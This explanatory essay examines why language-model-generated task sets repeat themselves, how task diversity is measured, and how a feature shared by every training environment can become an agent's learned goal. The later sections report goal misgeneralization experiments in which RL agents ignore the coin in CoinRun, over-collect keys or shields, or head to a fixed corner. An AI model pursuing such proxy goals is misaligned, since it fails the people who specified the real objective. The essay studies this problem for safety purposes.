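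Typicality bias may well be real, but a harder problem for the typicality account is that most of the clustering in the open models tested appeared before any training on preference data. Researchers can check this because some developers publish a copy of their model after every training stage. Fortier and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four such models. Answers to the same request were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages increased the similarity only modestly. Parikh found much the same with one-word answers. OLMo 3.1 32B gave the most common answer 23 per cent of the time as a base model, 54 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 58 per cent after preference training. In another open model, Tülu 3 8B, preference training slightly reduced the figure, from 22 to 19 per cent. Commercial developers don't publish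 the intermediate versions that would show whether clustering also appears this early in the models used in OMNI-EPIC or Eurekaverse.

### Rigid prompt formats

A generator normally fills in the same prompt template for every task. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that structured templates reduce the diversity of a model's output. For example, in the base-model experiment, a chatbot greeting of a few words was enough to make the metaphors cluster, even though it had no bearing on their content.

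Worked examples also affect clustering. Fortier and colleagues gave base models three well-known metaphors before asking for a new one, and repeated the test with other sets. Nature-themed examples moved answers towards mist, seeds and fog. Conventional examples could increase clustering, while less common or implausible ones moderately reduced it. GPT-4o's reuse of the example's numbers in Eurekaverse looks like the same effect.

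The size of a format effect is hard to predict. When Parikh dropped the instruction to reply with one word, the share of "oak" barely changed, from 94 to 95 per cent of answers. But when he asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead of "a gemstone", which means nearly the same thing, the share of "diamond" rose from 30 to 88 per cent. Whoever writes a generator's template makes many such choices of wording without testing the alternatives, and each choice applies to every task in the set.

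Asking for something unusual doesn't necessarily solve this. When Parikh asked the same 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits, up from 4 for the plain request. However, most of the answers moved to a different pair of favourites, with durian making up 44 per cent and rambutan another 34.

### Calls that cannot see one another

When a language model writes each task in a separate call, it has only the text of that call to work from. Each answer is an independent draw from the same distribution, so nothing corrects for what earlier draws produced. A person who writes a hundred obstacle courses, by contrast, remembers the earlier ones and can decide that enough of them have a platform straight ahead.

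Two independent calls agree 38 per cent of the time when the shares are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, which is the sum of the squared shares, and 50 per cent of the time with the sharpened shares of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Rare options are affected more. An option with a 1 per cent share has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a hundred calls.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a request for a joke about coffee. Five separate calls return the same joke, about a coffee that got mugged, while one call that asks for five jokes returns five different ones. They attribute this to the two requests having different modes. The most likely response to a request for one joke is a particular joke, but the most likely list of five contains several different jokes, because lists of jokes in the training text rarely repeat an entry. Their technique asks for several answers in one call and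 also has the model state a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers in one call without probabilities did about as well, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from having the other answers in context.

Eurekaverse generates its first set of courses in independent calls, while its later prompts and OMNI-EPIC's show the model some earlier tasks. But a model can only avoid repeating what it has been shown. If the descriptions of earlier tasks mention ramps and gaps but not the goal's position, nothing in the next prompt shows that the goal has been in the same place every time.

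### How much models repeat themselves and one another

Spreading calls across several models may reduce clustering if the models have different habits. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, such as for slogans, stories or product descriptions, and chose 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1, with a common setting that excludes the least likely tokens.

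Jiang and colleagues compared the answers by turning each into an embedding and calculating cosine similarities, the method OMNI-EPIC uses to find related tasks. When one model answered one request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Jiang and colleagues call this combination of repetition within a model and similarity between models an artificial hivemind.

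The best-known example in "Artificial Hivemind" is a request for a metaphor about time. The paper plots the answers from 25 models in two dimensions and describes two clusters, a large one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues at Stanford disputed much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models for metaphors on time and 11 other topics and found more than two clusters in every case. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings kept only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation, which can make the data look simpler than they are. The team also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. "River" appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers and "weaver" in 13.6 per cent, along with many rarer comparisons. Some answers offered several. In the original study's data,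 from 43 of its models, "river" appeared in 90.2 per cent of answers and weaving in only 3.3 per cent.

With that correction, the two clusters disappear, but the models' outputs still don't look diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't dispute that the outputs concentrate on one comparison. They also found that time was among the least varied of their 12 topics, so this famous example overstates how repetitive models usually are. For someone generating environments, one dominant answer with a few rare alternatives may be worse than two equally common answers, which would at least provide plenty of examples of each.

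Their objection to the similarity scores is more serious. Two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will score well above two answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. The team measured this by pairing answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8, even under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times as high, and repeated ideas could explain the difference, but the effect is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests implied. The same objection applies to the similarity scores that Fortier and colleagues reported for successive training stages,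 but not to their counts of river and thief metaphors.

Jiang and colleagues also had no human answers to compare with. People have described time as a river since antiquity, so a thousand people asked for a metaphor for time might cluster on that one too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for three requests but dropped the answers because they suspected a language model had written most of them.

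Parikh's study partly fills this gap, at least for single words. Psychologists had already asked American students to list members of categories such as trees and fruits, and had recorded which one each person named first. Across the 20 categories that the two studies shared, the most common answer made up an average of 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the people's first answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the 20. For trees, "oak" made up 95 per cent of the models' answers and 31 per cent of the people's first answers. This isn't a matched experiment, because the students wrote lists while the models gave one word, and the human data date from around 2004. But it avoids the problem with embeddings, because two answers count as the same only if they are the same word.

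Mixing models may also help less than one would hope, because models that didn't give the most popular answer mostly agreed on the second most popular. When models were asked for a condiment, for example, 91 per cent of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

The two teams also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues found that a sampling method meant to increase variety left most of the similarity in place, and they want developers to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other approaches. They reworded the metaphor request in five ways, and every version spread the embeddings out. Among the answers they could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent under the strongest versions. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, though,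 so their evidence for rewording is limited.

### A collapsed default and a missing capability

A model that keeps writing the same thing might be unable to write anything else, or it might be able to but rarely do so. Either kind of model could produce a thousand courses with the platform straight ahead. A different request might be enough if the model has the ability, but otherwise the fix is to train or choose a different model.

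*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) separated the two with a very large sample. Language models wrote about 70,000 prompts from combinations of 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, and 16 open models wrote 1.1 million poems in response. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems, and models from the Ministral family began 16.8 per cent of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

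Even the least varied model rhymed 3,794 different words in 9,817 different pairs, counting only rhymes at most two lines apart. But the most frequent 1 per cent of pairs accounted for between 31 and 50 per cent of all uses, depending on the model. The researchers had at first doubted that the models could really rhyme, because the same few pairs kept appearing. They now describe the models as lazy, meaning that they use little of their large inventory of rhymes.

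In 1,442 published human poems, the top 1 per cent of rhyming pairs covered about 12 per cent of uses. This comparison is rough because the human collection is far smaller, and such percentages tend to rise as a collection grows. The range of rare rhymes found also depends partly on the prompts, which covered 248 subjects in many different wordings. Sending one prompt a million times would presumably have produced fewer rare rhymes.

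The distinction is easy to apply to the platform. Any model that can write `y=0` can write `y=3`, so a set with no platforms off to the side would almost certainly reflect a collapsed default. More complicated features are harder to classify. If no generated course has a door that opens only after the robot presses a switch, the model may never have written one, or it may have written one in code that failed the checks. The finished set doesn't include the failures, so telling these cases apart requires checking the generator's logs or asking the model directly for such a door.

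### From prose to environment code

These studies measured metaphors, slogans, poems and one-word answers. None examined a reward function or ran a simulator, so applying their results to environment code is an inference.

The comparison is reasonable in some respects. The same models write short answers and environment code by the same process of drawing tokens, and choosing a coordinate is a lot like naming a tree, because the answer is short and many values would do. But a generator's prompts are longer than "Name a tree" and change as the archive grows. Developers also train models to write code by rewarding programs that pass tests, and whether a program passes doesn't depend on how familiar its text is. By the formula above, a course with the platform at y = 0 and one with it at y = 3 would keep their relative shares if both passed, so this training would leave any existing imbalance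 unchanged.

Code, unlike a metaphor, can also call a random number generator. If a program draws the platform's position at random at the start of each episode, a model could write almost the same program a thousand times and still produce a thousand different layouts. The repetition is then in the limits of the random draw, such as the maximum sideways shift that GPT-4o copied in Eurekaverse.

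## How much generated tasks repeat

Two environments can have nearly the same description and very different code, or the reverse, so any measure of repetition depends on what the researchers compared. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, October 2024) compared tasks from the generators GenSim, RoboGen and BBSEA by both their descriptions and their recorded motion. RoboGen builds a scene for each task and trains a simulated arm in it, partly by reinforcement learning. BBSEA has ChatGPT choose a sequence of ready-made movements to carry out each task.

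All three systems date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results describe language models that are now old. Chen and colleagues reran the released code with newer models and found that some of the tasks were better made, but they didn't repeat the diversity comparison. The sets they analysed were small, with 74 tasks from GenSim, 32 from RoboGen and 75 from BBSEA.

### Comparing task descriptions

Their first measure turns each task description into an embedding e, then calculates

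div = −(1/N) Σᵢ log[ (1/(N−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ eᵢ · eⱼ ]

where N is the number of tasks. If every embedding has length 1, eᵢ · eⱼ is the cosine similarity of two descriptions. The expression in square brackets is therefore one task's average similarity to all the others. The negative logarithm turns a low similarity into a high number, and the outer sum averages that number over the tasks, so a higher score means more varied descriptions.

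Take three toy tasks: reach the red platform, reach the blue platform, and push a box onto a pad. Suppose the two platform descriptions have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the box description. (These values are invented.)

| Task | Average similarity to the other two | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Red platform | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Blue platform | 0.6 | 0.51 |
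| Box and pad | 0.3 | 1.20 |

The average of the last column is 0.74. Three tasks with a similarity of 0.476 between every pair would get the same score, although none would be a near-copy of another. If all three programs put their target straight ahead of the robot, moving the targets to the side would change the code but not the descriptions, so the score would stay at 0.74.

Chen and colleagues calculated the score with four encoders, the models that produce the embeddings. MiniLM and MPNet are small models trained to compare sentences, and the other two are Llama models, which are large general-purpose language models.

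| Whole task set | MiniLM | MPNet | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.2-90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenSim | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| RoboGen | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| BBSEA | 1.28 | 1.10 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

When the descriptions are encoded with MiniLM, BBSEA's are by far the most varied. With Llama-3.1-70B the three systems score almost the same, and with Llama-3.2-90B GenSim scores highest. The same GenSim descriptions score 0.75 with one encoder and 0.25 with another, which correspond to typical average similarities of about 0.47 and 0.78 if the logarithm is natural. The absolute numbers therefore mean very little by themselves, and even the ranking depends on the encoder.

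Many of BBSEA's drawer tasks have nearly identical descriptions, such as opening the drawer by its handle, so they give some indication of which encoder measures diversity better. With MiniLM, the drawer tasks get a diversity score of 0.37 and BBSEA's tabletop tasks get 1.22, which fits what a person would notice on reading them. With Llama-3.1-70B, the scores are 0.27 and 0.24, which rates the drawer tasks as slightly more varied. Chen and colleagues suggest that the encoders respond to different parts of a description because they were trained differently, and they conclude that text comparison doesn't reliably capture the diversity of generated tasks.

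That seems right for comparisons between systems, but sentence encoders can still help distinguish varied sets of texts from repetitive ones. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) cites a benchmark made up of sets of short human-written texts, some varied in content and others repetitive. On one part of the benchmark, a sentence encoder from the same family as MiniLM separated the two kinds of set with 89.7 per cent accuracy. Chen and colleagues have no comparable check on their diversity scores. They asked 18 robotics researchers to rate 20 tasks, but only for realism and completion.

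A poor description can also distort the score. RoboGen supports more types of task and more complicated scenes than BBSEA, yet it scored lower with MiniLM, which Chen and colleagues attribute to vague descriptions. GenSim scored low because all its tasks involve moving things on a tabletop. Its set also included the template tasks the generator had worked from, so the score doesn't measure only what GPT-4 wrote.

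### Near-copies in a large set

Average similarity can miss near-copies, as the red and blue platforms show, and the problem grows with the size of the set. In a set of 43,300 tasks, each task is compared with 43,299 others, so one exact copy of a task would raise that task's average similarity by about 0.00002.

*AgentMercury* (Jeong and Yoon, August 2026) describes a generator of simulated companies in which a language model agent uses software tools to find and change business records. Its task set has about ten tasks for each of 4,326 companies. Jeong and Yoon compared the tasks' wording using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the rest of the collection. The average similarity between two tasks was only 0.13, but the median similarity between each task and its closest match was 0.83, and 8.3 per cent of tasks had a closest match with a similarity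 above 0.99.

Only 17 per cent of the near-twin pairs came from the same company. If having ten tasks per company explained the repetition, the figure should have been about 78 per cent. Jeong and Yoon conclude that much of the repetition comes from templates that tasks share across companies. The repetition is therefore weak evidence of mode collapse, because a template can produce near-identical wording even if the language model's own choices would have been varied.

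Jeong and Yoon are measuring their own system and have an interest in presenting it as varied, which makes their figures on near-twin tasks more believable than a flattering average would be. They also argue that wording is a poor guide to how tasks differ, because two almost identically worded tasks can involve different tools and records. When they sorted the tasks into nine clusters by wording, all nine contained a similar mix of business areas, user roles and numbers of tools.

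### Comparing tools and success checks

Jeong and Yoon then described each task by the tools available to the agent, using a list with a 1 for every tool present and a 0 for every tool absent. This time, the tasks clustered by business area, with separate regions for customer records, billing, project management and support. Jeong and Yoon take this as evidence that the tasks vary mainly in their tools.

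The way the tools are built makes this result less impressive. Every company has the same ten core tools: four for an employee directory, three for email and three for Slack. Each additional type of record adds four tools, to search, list, get and update those records, so a company can have only 10, 14, 18, 22 or 26 tools. Tools for searching invoices and searching support tickets are listed separately, so they count as completely different, even though an agent might use them in much the same way. The clusters show that the tools have different names and act on different records, but not that they require different skills.

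Counts of distinct items have a similar weakness. Jeong and Yoon report that their full collection of 4,783 companies covers 14 industries, while the tasks they used for training cover 2,287 distinct industry descriptions. Both counts can be correct, since the first uses broad categories and the second uses the wording of each company's description. The tasks also cover 842 tools, but a set with many distinct items can still be dominated by a few of them. Customer-record tasks made up between 53 and 61 per cent of every cluster they found, and the most common user role, Account Manager, had a similar share.

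The whole set has only six user roles, and its success checks take only three forms: a record exists, a field has a certain value, or a field doesn't have a certain value. These limits matter for training however many industries the set covers. For example, every company has an employee directory. If the directory always contained the address the agent needs, an agent could learn to start every task there, which would work in all 4,326 companies but fail in one that kept its contacts somewhere else.

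In one training run, the agent received training updates from only 3,200 of the tasks. They came from 2,313 companies and included 638 of the 842 tools, so the sample kept much of the full set's breadth. But every task in the sample had the same ten core tools, and adding companies wouldn't change that.

### Comparing what happens in the simulator

Chen and colleagues added a measure based on recorded motion because a description leaves out most of what a robot senses and does. They trained a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation (camera images and joint positions) from what has happened so far and the robot's next action. If a group of tasks always involves the same kind of motion, the network should need only a few recordings to predict the rest. A varied group should be hard to predict at first and become easier as the network trains on more recordings.

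Researchers recorded 40 episodes of each GenSim and RoboGen task. They trained DreamerV3 world models on 10, 20 and 40 of those episodes and tested each model on all 40. In GenSim's "Piles" group, where the robot always pushes small pellets across the table to a target area, the error was 68.3 after training on 10 episodes and 14.5 after 40. In the "Placement" group, where the objects and the ways of placing them vary, the error was 245.0 after 10 episodes and 29.5 after 40.

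The difference at 10 episodes is the informative one, because a network trained on all 40 episodes has already seen everything in its test, and its error shows only how well it fits its training data. The network also made ten passes through whatever recordings it had, so more recordings meant more training, and some of the fall in error would probably have happened in any group. Even the difference at 10 episodes may not reflect only how varied the tasks are, because the error in predicting camera images can also depend on the size and colour of the objects.

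Comparisons between systems are harder to trust. BBSEA's drawer tasks had near-identical descriptions, yet their error after 10 episodes was 402.4, higher than that of any GenSim group. This may be because the motion was varied. However, Chen and colleagues also had only 256 BBSEA recordings in total, kept the failed attempts, and cut the recordings into shorter sequences than they used for the other systems. Any of these could have affected the error.

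The most useful finding came from RoboGen, where the errors were low from the start. Its tabletop group had an error of 16.2 after 10 episodes and 6.4 after 40. The two groups included tasks such as turning a tap to adjust the water and moving a chair, so readers wouldn't guess from the descriptions that the recordings were so predictable. Chen and colleagues attribute the low errors to RoboGen's design, which started every episode of a task from the same initial state. They changed the random seed between recordings, but this didn't vary the starting state.

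RoboGen's equivalent of the toy code's `reset` function put the robot and the platform in the same places every time. A list of thirty-two tasks can look varied even if each task gives the robot only one situation to practise, and comparing the descriptions would not reveal this. Policies trained on the recordings coped badly with changes, which Chen and colleagues later blamed on these fixed starts and on poor solutions from reinforcement learning. With identical starts, a policy is more likely to memorise a sequence of moves than to learn a proxy goal.

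### How repetitive are instructions that people wrote?

These scores don't show that language models repeat themselves more than people do. Robotics training data was repetitive long before language models wrote any of it. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) examined the instructions in five collections that researchers use to train and test robot policies. In each, fewer than 2 per cent of the instructions were distinct. RT-1, the best known, has more than 3.7 million instruction sentences, but only 577 are distinct, and together they use only 49 different words.

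Most of the duplication in those instructions comes from attaching the same command to many recorded attempts at the same task, much as one GenSim program can produce many scenes. The fairer figure for RT-1 is therefore the 577 distinct commands. Even these follow templates, with one object or location swapped for another, so they aren't examples of people writing freely. Wanna and colleagues describe TacoPlay, another of the five, as templated too, and suggest that LIBERO is as well. Language Table has more natural instructions, 127,370 of them distinct, though they use only 928 different words. Physical limits also contribute to the repetition, since new objects and new tasks require money and training time.

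These datasets show that human-made training sets can be extremely narrow, but they don't provide a clean human baseline. Wanna and colleagues include a more useful comparison from outside robotics, between OASST2 and Alpaca. OASST2 contains requests that volunteers and other contributors wrote for a chatbot, and Alpaca, from 2023, contains requests that a language model generated from a set of examples. They measured the overlap between sampled pairs of requests within each dataset using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average was 0.05 for OASST2 and 0.10 for Alpaca. OASST2 also had a larger vocabulary, with 35,445 different words in about 42,000 sentences, compared with 18,141 in about 53,000 for Alpaca.

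Counting exact duplicates gave the opposite result. Of the generated sentences, 99.81 per cent were distinct, compared with 93.33 per cent of the human ones. People repeat short phrases word for word. In SCOUT, a collection of spoken exchanges between people and a robot, only 39.4 per cent of the commanders' sentences were distinct, although two sentences picked at random had little in common. A generator can avoid exact repeats and still produce similar content, so removing duplicates from its output may make it look more varied than it is.

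This comparison isn't matched either, because the two groups of requests served different purposes and some of the human ones were very long. Neither collection describes simulated worlds. A proper test would give people and a language model the same simulator, the same starting tasks and the same instruction to add something different, and compare what they wrote. Without such a test, the evidence supports the claim that generated task sets contain a lot of repetition, but not that they contain more than people would have produced.

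### Finding a feature that never changes

A set of tasks can be diverse overall and still share a constant feature. For example, a thousand courses could all have the platform straight ahead, yet have varied descriptions, many different objects and hardly any near-duplicates.

An average similarity score can reflect the platform's position only if the descriptions mention it. OMNI-EPIC's descriptions do say where objects are, so all thousand could contain the phrase "straight ahead". That would slightly raise the similarity of every pair, but without another set to compare against, nobody could tell that the score was too high. The embedding map that Faldor and colleagues used to measure how widely OMNI-EPIC's tasks spread has the same limitation. Searching for near-duplicates doesn't help either, because it finds only pairs of tasks that match in almost every respect, and the platforms in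 the remaining tasks could all still be at y = 0 after every near-duplicate was deleted.

Prediction error is a little more helpful, since it led Chen and colleagues to RoboGen's identical starts. But the low errors in GenSim's Piles group had a different cause, the shared pushing motion, and the researchers could distinguish the two causes only because they knew how each system worked. A constant direction would presumably make a robot's motion somewhat easier to predict, but with so much else varying, the effect could be too small to notice.

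Another possibility is to compare the code itself with the method that Khoriaty and colleagues developed for written answers. They put several answers one after another into a base model's context and measure how surprising the last one is to the model, in bits per byte of text. If the answers share a pattern, the model picks it up from the earlier ones and finds the last one easier to predict. They average this over many orderings to get a value a, then multiply it by a coherence term:

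D = C × a, with C = 2^(−h)

where h is the average surprise per byte when the model reads each answer by itself. Random characters are always surprising, so without C they would count as extremely diverse. With h at 1 bit per byte, C is 0.5, and at 4 bits it is about 0.06.

The method detected a loss of diversity at every stage of training in an open model, OLMo 2 7B. On human-labelled texts its best accuracy was 84.6 per cent, compared with 89.7 for the sentence encoder. Khoriaty and colleagues also tested it on scrambled texts that shared a few templates. The base model predicted these texts better as it read more of them, which they interpret as the model recognising the templates. That is encouraging for measuring repetition in generated tasks, but the method's final score failed here, rating the scrambled set as more diverse than a readable one.

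The method could reveal repeated coordinates in environment code, but the most ordinary ones would be the hardest to detect. Suppose a base model already gives 0 a probability of 0.9 after `y=`. Encoding that 0 takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so conditioning on earlier programs with the same value can save at most that much in a program that may take thousands of bits to encode. The straight-ahead platform would therefore barely affect the total score. A strange constant with a probability of 0.01 would take about 6.6 bits, and nearly all of them could be saved.

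Direct counts of a particular property work much better. Wanna and colleagues made a grid of the verbs and objects in RT-1's instructions and found that the robot is often told to pick up a banana but never to move one next to something else. A robot could therefore ignore the verb whenever an instruction mentions a banana. They didn't test whether any robot does this, but the grid shows which instructions to test. Task names alone can also reveal repetition. Seven of the ten GenSim tasks that Chen and colleagues had people rate mention colour in their titles, which is a more specific clue than a diversity score of 0.75.

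To check the platform's position, one would run each program's `reset` function many times and record where the platform ends up, because reading the code isn't always enough when a program draws positions at random. The choice of coordinates also matters. If `reset` gives the robot a random position and heading, then puts the platform five metres in front of it, the platform's x and y values will be spread across the map. Both would pass a check for variety, even though the angle between the robot's heading and the platform would be 0 every time.

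A sample can also miss rare exceptions. If a person checks 100 randomly chosen courses and finds every platform straight ahead, up to about 3 per cent of the full set could still have platforms to the side, at 95 per cent confidence. In a set of a thousand, that would be up to about 30 courses, perhaps enough to affect what the robot learns.

Software could do much of this by extracting hundreds of positions, angles, distances and counts from each world and listing those that hardly vary. The list would be long, but most of it would be harmless, such as gravity and the size of the robot, which are the same in all thousand courses. The platform's direction also hardly varies, but this matters because it makes a proxy goal possible.

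## How a feature shared by all tasks can become the learned goal

If the platform is straight ahead in every course, a robot that just drives forward earns the same reward as one that looks for the platform. The behaviour that training produces therefore depends on the learner's inductive bias, the tendency of a particular network and learning algorithm to reach some solutions more readily than others.

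When an episode ends also matters. In the toy code, the episode ends as soon as the robot is on the platform, so a robot that only drives forward never drives off the far side. If the robot had to stay on the platform for ten seconds to earn its reward, driving forward would fail, and the reward would distinguish the two goals even with the platform straight ahead.

In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. It scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and searches for weights on these features that reproduce her choices. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three. Both times, she chose the only direct flight, which was at night, over two flights with a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce both choices, but an assistant with these weights prefers expensive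 flights at night. Alice's dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices, so the assistant can learn little from them about how she feels about price.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that if the training situations are ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations. The lemma does not show that this is likely. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback. Driving forward seems like a good candidate for such a proxy, since a robot can do it without recognising a platform.

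### The chance that no environment separates the goals

Let e be the chance that a generated environment separates the intended goal from the proxy. If a generator produces N environments independently, the chance that none of them does so is

(1 − e)^N

With e at 0.001, this is about 0.82 for 200 environments and 0.05 for 3,000. On this calculation, a designer worried about homogeneity should simply generate more courses.

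The trouble is that e might be 0. Perhaps the worked example in the prompt has its target straight ahead and the model copies this every time, or the file format has no way to express a target off to the side. Let q be the probability that the generator never varies the feature. The chance that no environment separates the goals is then

q + (1 − q)(1 − e)^N

Only the second term shrinks as N grows, so the total can't fall below q. The table uses e = 0.001 throughout.

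| Environments (N) | Chance of no separating environment, q = 0 | Chance of no separating environment, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | below 0.001 | 0.30 |

More samples don't help with the remaining 0.30 because they all share the same cause. If the generator copies the example's layout, the hundred-thousandth course will have the platform straight ahead, just like the first. Repeated identical placements also make this explanation more likely. After 3,000 courses without a platform off to the side, the probability that the generator never varies the placement rises from 0.3 to about 0.9 (0.30 divided by 0.33).

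The values of e and q here are invented, and a real generator may not fit either case. It might vary the feature under some prompts and never under others. Many features could also matter. If there were 20, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of never varying, the chance that at least one stayed fixed would be about 64 per cent. N should count only the environments that train the same policy. OMNI-EPIC trains a separate policy for each task, so a moving platform in one task has little effect on a policy trained on another, unless that policy started as a copy of the one trained with the moving platform.

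### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralization has the same structure as the platform example, with e deliberately set to 0. CoinRun is a side-view video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 generated levels that varied in layout but always had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. After 200 million training steps, the researchers moved the coin to random places within the agent's reach. The agent still got through the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

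An agent that ignores coins will still hit some by accident, so the researchers also worked out how often it would run into an invisible one. The agent missed the visible coin less often than it would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper with the same name as the game, reports that a standard agent did 3.63 per cent better than expected, and suggests that the agent may just have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

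The coin had always been at the far right and next to a wall, so training could have produced at least two proxies for it. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it seems to have learned to move right. The learning algorithm also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The same levels had therefore produced two different proxies within one system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this experiment to illustrate goal misgeneralization, but it describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, which the result with the passable wall makes doubtful.

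When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the 100,000 training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions, and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level also went for coins elsewhere. This is fairly hopeful for anyone generating environments, because the agents learned to go to the coin without having seen it in every part of the level.

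### Mazes, keys and monsters

The same approach worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse kept going to that corner when they moved the cheese. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere as the region grew, but it still relied on the location until the region was quite large. A generator that moves its platforms slightly from side to side might therefore leave the proxy goal mostly intact.

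In another of their mazes, the agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. Every training level had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it opened chests.

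A person looking through those levels would see keys and chests in many places and might not think to count them. Episode length is even easier to overlook. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In a 200-step test, it often destroyed all the monsters and kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agent then experienced the world without monsters.

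This agent collected some apples in training and never received a reward for a shield, so it had some information about which of the two mattered. It collected more shields than it should have, but fewer than an agent that always preferred them would have. In real cases too, a proxy may often distort the intended goal without completely replacing it.

### How many separating environments are enough?

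The formula above counts a single separating environment as success, which is too generous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show why. They scale rewards so that each episode's total is between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training environments that separate the goals. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly everywhere loses at most 1 in each separating environment and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.01, the policy scores within 0.01 of the best possible score. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so it could easily stop at such a policy.

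They tested this in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier experiments, with α set to 0, 1, and values between 0.00001 and 0.1. Each update used newly generated levels. They then tested the agents only on separating levels.

| Experiment | What stayed the same in most training levels | Share of separating levels at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Coin at the far right | 2 per cent, the smallest share tried above 0 |
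| Cheese in the corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese in the top left corner | About 10 per cent |
| Keys and chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10 per cent |
| Cheese on a dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Cheese and dish in the same place | About 1 per cent |

Below these shares, agents scored well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy on the separating ones. Training for much longer helped slightly in the world with the dish. Every update brought new levels, so longer training would have shown agents more separating levels in total. The share of separating levels therefore seems to matter more than their number.

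This changes what the probability model implies. With e at 0.001 and N at 3,000, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one separating course, but the expected number is only three. That is 0.1 per cent of the set, a tenth of the lowest share that worked in the table. Generating 100,000 courses would raise the expected number to about 100 but leave the share at 0.1 per cent. So even when q is 0, sampling more from the same generator may not help. To change the share, designers have to change what the generator produces or select which courses the agent trains on, for instance by favouring those where its score falls furthest below the best possible.

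These were small worlds with small networks, and the required share differed tenfold between them. A larger network might learn from rarer examples. I would treat the percentages as a warning against relying on a handful of exceptions, not as targets for a generator.

### Which feature the agent learns

In the CoinRun levels, the agent relied on position more than on the sight of the coin. To see which of two visual features an agent would favour, Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. This looks like a preference for colour over shape, which would be the wrong goal if the designer had wanted the agent to seek lines.

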